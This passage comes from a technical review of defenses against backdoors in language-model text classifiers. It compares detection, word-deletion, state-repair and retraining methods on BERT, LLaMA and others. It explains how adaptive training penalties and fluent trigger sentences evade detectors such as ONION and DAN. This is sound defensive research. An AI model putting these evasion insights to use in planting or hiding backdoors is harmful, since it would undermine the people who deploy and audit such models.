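DUP's detector was by far the most consistent, with an average miss rate of 4% across the three datasets on these models. For the two main triggers, it did worst on BERT with AG's News, where it missed 40% of the items with rare words and 19% of those with the sentence. Hu and colleagues developed this detector, so it also needs an independent test.

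DAN did better in Chen and colleagues' earlier tests on RoBERTa and DeBERTa, with one exception. On DeBERTa, it missed 44.92% of texts with the sentence trigger, compared with an average of less than 3% under the other five attacks. This is an early sign that success on BERT may not carry over to a similar model.

#### Repair on other models

Hu and colleagues ran DUP's retraining on all four models but BadActs' repair only on BERT. Yi and colleagues also used only BERT, as did Zhang and colleagues. We therefore don't know how well clamping works on BART, LLaMA or Qwen.

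The detection results show that the detector could seriously limit the defense. The backdoor still works on texts that NAS misses, so BadActs at the 5% threshold would leave attack success at about 81% or more for rare-word attacks on BART, however good the repair was. Clamping every text would avoid this problem, but the resulting loss of clean accuracy on these models is also unknown.

Even the largest of these classifiers, at about three billion weights, is far smaller than today's leading language models.

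### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows that the defender looks for unusual hidden states can add a training penalty on the distance between triggered and clean states. DAN, BadActs and DUP each test their own defense against this kind of attack, all on BERT and SST-2. The table gives the results in percent.

| Defense and measure | Trigger | Ordinary attack | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
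| DAN, false acceptance rate | Rare word | 0.00 | 1.48 |
| DAN, false acceptance rate | Sentence | 0.27 | 10.16 |
| BadActs, poisoned accuracy | Rare word | 81.14 | 75.00 |
| BadActs, poisoned accuracy | Sentence | 68.75 | 67.32 |
| DUP, attack success after retraining | Rare word | 1.64 | 3.51 |
| DUP, attack success after retraining | Sentence | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The three defenses use different measures, so the table doesn't show which is the most robust. The penalty was also general, and no team tested an attack designed against the specific score or repair its defense uses, so the results are closer to a minimum test than to a worst case.

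#### DAN

In Chen and colleagues' tests with the penalty, attack success without a defense stayed at 99.9% or higher for both triggers, and clean accuracy was no lower than that of an unpoisoned model. DAN still caught about 90% of texts with the trigger sentence, but RAP's miss rate for rare words rose from 0.61% to 98.74%.

Chen and colleagues found that the penalty greatly reduced the overall distance between triggered and clean states, but the triggered states stayed far from the clean ones at some layers. DAN uses the largest distance from any layer, so one such layer is enough for it to flag a text. Chen and colleagues conclude that hiding a trigger at every layer is difficult. This would give DAN an advantage over detectors that use a single layer.

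However, the test started from DAN's most favorable results. For the sentence trigger, the penalty raised DAN's miss rate from 0.27% to 10.16%, but Hu and colleagues measured 95.61% without any penalty. Whatever made DAN fail in Hu and colleagues' tests had a much larger effect than the attacker's adaptation did in Chen and colleagues' tests.

#### BadActs

Yi and colleagues tested only the clamping half of BadActs against the adapted attack. In that test, their clean accuracies for the ordinary attacks match their results for clamping every text, not their results with the detector on. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the detector, NAS, would still flag the adapted attack's texts.

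Because there are only two labels, the poisoned accuracies in the table imply that attack success rose from 18.86% to 25.00% for rare words and from 31.25% to 32.68% for the sentence. Those increases are small, but they hold only if every triggered text gets clamped. If the penalty kept most neurons within the three-sigma intervals that NAS uses, many triggered texts would go through the original network unchanged. Attack success could then be far higher than 25% or 33%.

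Yi and colleagues report that some neurons stayed far from their clean values despite the penalty, so NAS may still partly work. But NAS needs enough of these neurons to make a triggered text stand out from clean ones, and Yi and colleagues don't report its AUROC or miss rate under the adapted attack.

The penalty did more damage with the triggers that BadActs already handled badly. Poisoned accuracy fell from 46.27% to 38.38% for style triggers and from 57.24% to 43.64% for syntax triggers. Both of the lower figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels.

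#### DUP

Hu and colleagues measured attack success only after DUP had retrained the model, so their results also don't show how well the detector itself performed. With the penalty, attack success changed little for the two main triggers but rose from 5.81% to 12.28% for style triggers and from 5.48% to 8.44% for syntax triggers.

Hu and colleagues suggest that DUP stayed effective because its SS score, which measures changes between layers, still reveals triggers after the penalty has reduced the distances. This is plausible because the penalty doesn't act on that score directly. But they don't report how DUP performs without SS against the adapted attack, and SS contributed little against ordinary attacks on BERT.

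## Is moving the hidden state better than rejecting the input, deleting words or retraining?

In tests on BERT, retraining removed the rare-word and sentence backdoors more completely than moving hidden states did, but the most effective retraining methods need examples of triggered text. Moving hidden states needs only clean examples, and unlike rejecting the input, it still gives the user a label. Deleting words works moderately well against rare-word triggers but hardly at all against a trigger sentence.

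| Response | What the defender needs | What the user gets | What stays in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection (DAN) | a clean set | no label | the whole backdoor |
| Word deletion (ONION, AttDef) | a second language model and a clean set | a label for the shortened text | the whole backdoor |
| State repair (BadActs) | a clean set | a label from the clamped hidden states | the whole backdoor |
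| Retraining (DUP) | a clean set, flagged triggered texts and time to train | a label from the retrained model | little of the backdoor |

### Rejecting the input

Rejecting the input takes the least computation. DAN uses hidden states from the same pass through the model that produces the label, whereas BadActs has to run each flagged text a second time with clamping.

False rejections harm ordinary users. Suppose a filter receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 contain a trigger. With a 5% false rejection rate, it would leave about 495 clean messages without a label. BadActs would flag about 1,980 clean messages at its 20% setting, but it would still label them, and most of the labels would be correct. At the average accuracy loss in its developers' tests, it would mislabel only about 37 more clean messages than the undefended model. However, one rerun found far larger losses.

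Rejection is still the better choice when a wrong label does more harm than a missing one, for example if a moderator can read the flagged messages. BadActs returns a label for every text, and on SST-2 it still gave the attacker's label to 19% of texts with rare-word triggers and 31% of those with the trigger sentence.

### Deleting suspicious words

#### ONION

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, remove words that make a text less fluent. They measure fluency with GPT-2, a language model that estimates the probability of each word from the words before it. If the surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, then

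perplexity = exp(average surprise per word)

ONION deletes each word in turn and calculates how much the perplexity falls:

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

Here p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and pᵢ is the perplexity without word i. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold, then gives the remaining text to the classifier. The defender sets the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy on clean validation texts. A 19-word review needs 20 perplexity calculations.

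In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, ONION removed both the trigger "mn" and the harmless word "screen" from a film review, and the classifier then gave the correct label. ONION removed the trigger from 690 of 912 triggered SST-2 sentences. The attack succeeded on all 222 others, however many other words ONION had deleted. It also succeeded on 18% of the 690, though the model would probably have mislabeled some of those anyway.

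#### Why a trigger sentence survives

Deleting one word completely removes a rare-word trigger, but it removes only one of the five words in the sentence trigger "I watch this 3D movie". The words in that sentence also make each other predictable, so none of them stands out.

For example, suppose a 19-word review has an average surprise of 4 per word, which gives a perplexity of about 55. Inserting "cf" adds 12 to the total surprise for the word itself and 4 more for the next word, which is now harder to predict. The perplexity rises to about 99, so "cf" gets a score of about 45.

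If the attacker inserts the five-word sentence instead, its first word has a surprise of 8 because it interrupts the review, the other four have an ordinary surprise of 4, and the surprise of the review's next word again rises by 4. The perplexity rises to only 76. If ONION deletes "I", "watch" becomes the unexpected word, and the perplexity goes up slightly to 77. Deleting "3D" has the same effect. Both words therefore score about −1, and ONION keeps them. Deleting the whole sentence would lower the perplexity by about 22, but ONION does not test that deletion.

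Several teams have rerun ONION on BERT and SST-2 to compare it with their own defenses. The table gives results, in percent, from Yi and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, *BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) and *Reformulation is All You Need* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025).

| Tested by | Rare word: attack success | Sentence: attack success | Rare word: clean accuracy | Sentence: clean accuracy |
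|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues (original) | 38.05 | 75.60 | 89.95 | 88.48 |
| Yi and colleagues | 25.77 | 93.97 | 86.22 | 86.77 |
| Hu and colleagues | 38.93 | 93.75 | 81.27 | 85.56 |
| Wu and colleagues | 49.32 | 91.67 | 89.40 | 88.07 |
| Jiang, Ma and colleagues | 19.49 | 95.31 | 87.73 | 87.36 |

In all four reruns of ONION, more than 90% of sentence attacks still succeeded. Its failure against trigger sentences is therefore much better established than most of the results for BadActs. BadActs protected better than ONION against trigger sentences in both teams' tests, but in Hu and colleagues' rerun it was only about a point better against rare words.

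Clean accuracy also fell further in the reruns, by 2 to 9 points compared with 1 to 2 in the original tests. Qi and colleagues break down clean accuracy by the number of words deleted from each sentence, and these figures combine to 87.8%, not the 89.95% they report overall. This suggests that the original loss was larger than reported. Accuracy was 90% on sentences that lost no words and 82% on the rest, though sentences with unusual words may be harder to classify even with no words deleted.

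#### AttDef

*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AttDef, which looks for words that dominate the prediction instead of words that disturb the text. AttDef first uses a separate language model, ELECTRA, to decide whether a text is likely to contain a trigger. It then calculates an attribution score for each word, which estimates how much the word contributed to the predicted label, and removes the words with the highest scores.

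A fluent trigger can still have a high attribution score, so AttDef should handle trigger sentences better than ONION does. It did in Yi and colleagues' tests on SST-2, but 71.27% of sentence attacks still succeeded, compared with 34.54% of rare-word attacks. Sentence attacks may survive because the sentence's influence is spread over several words, some of which AttDef leaves in the text.

AttDef can also delete evidence for the correct label, because a word such as "terrible" may have the most influence on a prediction for good reason. Clean accuracy fell most on the hate-speech dataset HSOL, from about 95% to 82–83%, probably because a toxic message can look harmless without its abusive word. BadActs barely reduced clean accuracy on the same dataset.

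#### Rewriting the whole text

Jiang, Ma and colleagues defend the classifier without finding the trigger. They ask GPT-4o to paraphrase each text, summarize it, and translate it into another language and back. The backdoored classifier labels all three versions, and the majority label becomes the prediction. With BERT on SST-2, attacks then succeeded 12.27% of the time with rare-word triggers and 13.72% with the sentence trigger, with no loss of clean accuracy. Three small GPT-2 models trained to imitate GPT-4o's rewriting did nearly as well (12.64% and 16.61%).

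These rates are lower than those BadActs achieved in its developers' tests, so working with words is not inherently worse than working with hidden states. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 277 texts, and every input needs three rewrites. The results with small local models are more useful, because a defender who can send every text to GPT-4o could also ask it for the label and stop using the suspicious classifier.

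### Retraining the model

#### How DUP unlearns the backdoor

DUP uses its detector to collect suspicious texts, then trains the model to respond differently to them. Hu and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the backdoored model, called the teacher, and train a second copy, the student. They leave the student's original weights fixed too and train only small additions called low-rank adapters. An adapter changes a weight matrix W to

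W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter has only 12,288.

The training loss is

L = −λ₁ · KL(student ‖ teacher) + λ₂ · (classification error on clean texts)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's on the flagged texts. The minus sign means training increases this difference. The second term keeps the student accurate on the clean set.

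Suppose the teacher gives a triggered negative review a 99% probability of being positive. The divergence is zero if the student gives the same probabilities, 1.6 if it gives both labels 50%, and 4.5 if it gives the negative label 99%. With two labels, moving away from the teacher on a triggered text means moving toward the true label.

With four topics, the first term does not favor the true one. For a given text, the divergence is largest when the student puts all its probability on the topic to which the teacher assigns the least, and that topic may also be wrong. The student can recover the true topic only through what it learns from clean texts. The lack of poisoned accuracy figures from Hu and colleagues therefore matters particularly for AG's News.

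Both parts of DUP's loss are necessary. In tests on BERT, removing the clean-text term eliminated the backdoor but made the model useless on clean text. Removing the unlearning term preserved clean accuracy but left the attack success rate almost unchanged, so DUP depends on the flagged texts.

False alarms can mislead this training. Suppose 1% of incoming texts contain a trigger, and the detector flags all of them plus 5% of clean texts. About 83% of the flagged texts are then clean, and for these the unlearning term pushes the student away from answers that are usually correct.

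#### Defenses that use the poisoned training data

Wu and colleagues get their triggered examples from the poisoned training set. Their method, BeDKD, copies the backdoored model and fine-tunes the copy on clean texts with deliberately wrong labels, while a second loss keeps its outputs and hidden states close to the original's. The copy loses its ability to classify ordinary text but largely keeps the backdoor. The two models' outputs therefore differ strongly on clean texts but remain similar on triggered ones, so BeDKD treats training texts with small differences as poisoned.

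BeDKD then alternates between training a student model to imitate the backdoored model on clean texts and training it to differ from that model on poisoned ones. It needed only 32 poisoned examples and 320 clean ones per class. After ordinary fine-tuning, attacks still succeeded 63% of the time with rare-word triggers and 72% of the time with the sentence trigger. BeDKD reduced both rates to zero.

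*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also requires the poisoned training set. The method trains only the word embeddings and finds those that change most, since a trigger is easier to learn than ordinary meaning. It replaces the most altered values in these embeddings with those of a meaningless padding token, then fine-tunes the model on a few clean texts.

#### A defense that needs only clean texts

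*MBTSAD* (Ding, Niu and Yi, 2025) retrains the backdoored model on clean texts in which words have been split at random points, so that "funny" becomes "fu nny". It uses no flagged inputs or poisoned data. The method then trains the original model to match the retrained model's attention patterns and hidden states. The split words are meant to make the model rely on more general features and weaken the link between the trigger and the target label.

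The table compares these defenses on BERT and SST-2, in percent.

| Defense | Data needed | Rare word: attack success | Sentence: attack success | Rare word: clean accuracy | Sentence: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUP | clean texts and flagged inputs | 1.64 | 0.22 | 88.96 | 90.17 |
| BeDKD | clean texts and the poisoned training set | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90.14 | 91.17 |
| Backdoor Token Unlearning | clean texts and the poisoned training set | 5.97 | 5.50 | 90.37 | 90.69 |
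| MBTSAD | 20% of the clean training data | 9.65 | not tested | 90.17 | not tested |

The results in each row were reported by the developers of that defense, and the attacks were not identical, so small differences between rows mean little. Clean accuracy was less than two points lower than in the undefended models in every case.

#### Can attack success be too low?

Some of these rates are lower than a successful repair should produce. Models with no backdoor mislabel about 18% of negative SST-2 reviews as positive when the reviews contain "I watch this 3D movie". After DUP's retraining, the rate was 0.22%, or about two reviews in 900, and after BeDKD's it was zero.

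The retrained models may have learned to treat the trigger as a sign of the opposite label. The unlearning losses encourage this because they reward the student for moving as far as possible from the backdoored model's answer, not for ignoring the trigger. An attacker might then be able to get a positive review classified as negative by adding the trigger sentence. The usual attack tests would not reveal this, since they leave out texts whose true label is already the target. BadActs is less likely to cause this reversal because it has no loss that pushes triggered texts toward another label.

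### What state repair has in its favor

BadActs leaves the weights unchanged, so the defender can switch the repair off at any time, for all texts or only some. DUP's adapters are separate from the original weights, so the defender can remove them too, but they affect every text while they are in place.

State repair also works on the first triggered text that arrives. DUP first has to collect enough flagged examples, and BeDKD needs training data that the recipient of a finished model usually doesn't have. MBTSAD weakens this argument because it doesn't need triggered examples either. It uses 20% of the training data, which for SST-2 is about 1,400 texts, not much more than the roughly 1,000 clean texts that BadActs uses. When MBTSAD's developers tested both methods against rare-word triggers, the attack success rate after MBTSAD was about half that after BadActs. They haven't tested MBTSAD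 against sentence triggers, where BadActs has its clearest advantage over word deletion.

### The backdoor stays in the model

The main argument against state repair is that every triggered text the detector misses still activates the backdoor. The protection also depends on keeping the detector and the learned intervals with the model, so anyone who copies only the weights gets a model with a working backdoor. A developer who fine-tunes the model further would have to relearn the intervals.

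Retraining can work even when the detector misses some triggered texts, because it changes how the model responds to all texts. With rare words on LLaMA, DUP's detector missed 32% of triggered SST-2 texts, but attack success after retraining was 1.43%. With syntax triggers on BERT, the detector missed 44%, and attack success fell to 5.48%. Retraining on the flagged texts evidently also corrected the model's response to the missed ones.

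A defender could use both methods, clamping flagged texts from the start and retraining once the detector has collected enough of them. BeDKD's result with 32 poisoned examples suggests that collecting enough might not take long, but almost none of those examples were false alarms. If triggers are rare and the false rejection rate is 20%, someone would have to check the flagged texts before using them for training.
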